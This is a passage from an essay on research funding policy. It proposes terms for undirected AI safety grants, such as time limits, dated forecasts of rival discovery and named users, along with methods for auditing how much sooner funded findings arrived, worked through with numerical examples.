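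The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has been more willing to fund theory. It funded Silverstein and Ganguli's work on learning rules, but theorists can't count on a second funding round. Schmidt Sciences has supported both kinds of research through its calls for proposals on detecting deception and on trustworthy AI.

These programmes leave a gap for small grants to people with an open question but no application in mind. Whether another funder should fill it depends on how many of those people the Simons Foundation and universities already support.

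### Terms for a grant

A funder can write terms that leave a team free to choose its questions but make the results easier to judge. The first of these terms is a time limit. The team can check its own direction every few weeks, as DeepMind's researchers do, while the funder decides on renewal after a year or two. The funder should announce its decision several months before the money runs out, or the limit may drive people away, as late renewals did in American medical laboratories.

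The second is a dated forecast of who else would find the result. Before work begins, the applicants name the nearest rival groups and estimate the chance that one of them will answer the same question within one, two and three years. Someone outside the team estimates this separately. If the outsider gives a 40% chance for the first year, the matching constant rate is −ln(0.6), or 0.51 per year, and the expected delay is about two years.

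Undirected research often finds things that nobody asked about, so a forecast made at the start will miss its best results. When a team sees something unexpected, it should write a second forecast before announcing the result. It can also ask outsiders to rate the result alongside invented ones, as Betley's team did for emergent misalignment. The team can also ask them how soon somebody else would have run the experiment, which Betley's survey did not ask.

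The third term is a named user, meaning a threat-directed team that has agreed to try the result by a certain date. The user should say what it would do without the result and how long that would take. A letter calling the research "valuable to the community" is not enough, because it doesn't commit anyone to trying the result. Ngo's objection is a good reason to require a user only at the first renewal for the most open-ended projects. By then, a group that studies how training generalises should be able to offer a safety team at least one prediction worth testing.

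If the funder is paying mainly to keep a team available, it is buying an option, so it also needs the trigger, plan and price that an option requires. It shouldn't use the option as an excuse when the team misses a deadline it had accepted for its ordinary research.

### Auditing the time gained

Two or three years after the grants end, an independent auditor should estimate how much sooner the findings arrived than they would have without the funding. The auditor can use the dated forecasts, rivals' papers and interviews with the named users. A random sample of grants is enough, as long as it includes the failures.

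Suppose 20 undirected grants produce four findings that safety teams used. Other groups independently reached two of them six months later each, and a third after 18 months. No other group has reached the fourth, and the auditor estimates its lead at three years. The total lead is 5.5 years, or about three months per grant. An auditor who looked only at the four successes would report an average lead of more than 16 months.

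A funder can use rejected proposals to check its estimates of how long questions would go unanswered without its support. When it funds a project, rivals may drop the question, so nobody sees when they would have answered it. When it rejects one, it can wait and see whether anyone else does the work. If outsiders gave the rejected questions a 40% chance of being answered within a year and 60% were, the expected delay was closer to 13 months than to two years, and the funder has been overvaluing its grants.

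Rejected proposals tend to be weaker, which may make their questions less attractive to other groups. A funder could avoid this bias by choosing at random among proposals of similar quality. If other groups answer 50% of the unfunded questions within two years, and somebody answers 70% of the funded ones, the difference would equal two standard errors with about 46 proposals in each group. Only the largest programmes make that many grants in a round, but several funders could combine their records.

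The same auditor should also examine a sample of threat-directed grants in the same way for comparison, since these may duplicate one another too. If undirected grants reveal failure modes three months sooner on average and threat-directed grants of the same size reveal them one month sooner, an auditor who looked only at the undirected grants might wrongly recommend cutting them.

Some warning signs can prompt a funder to look more closely before the audit:

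- The team reports steady progress on a measure that nobody outside its own field uses.
- The only users are other groups working on the same theory.
- Developers adopt the findings to train stronger models before any safety team tries them.
- The team asks for a second extension without a result that an outsider can check.
- Rivals keep publishing the same findings within weeks.

Each of these is a reason to estimate u, m, s or the time gained again before renewing the grant, but none proves that a project is worthless. A new theory may need several years before anyone outside the field can use it, and rivals who publish within weeks may confirm that a question was important.
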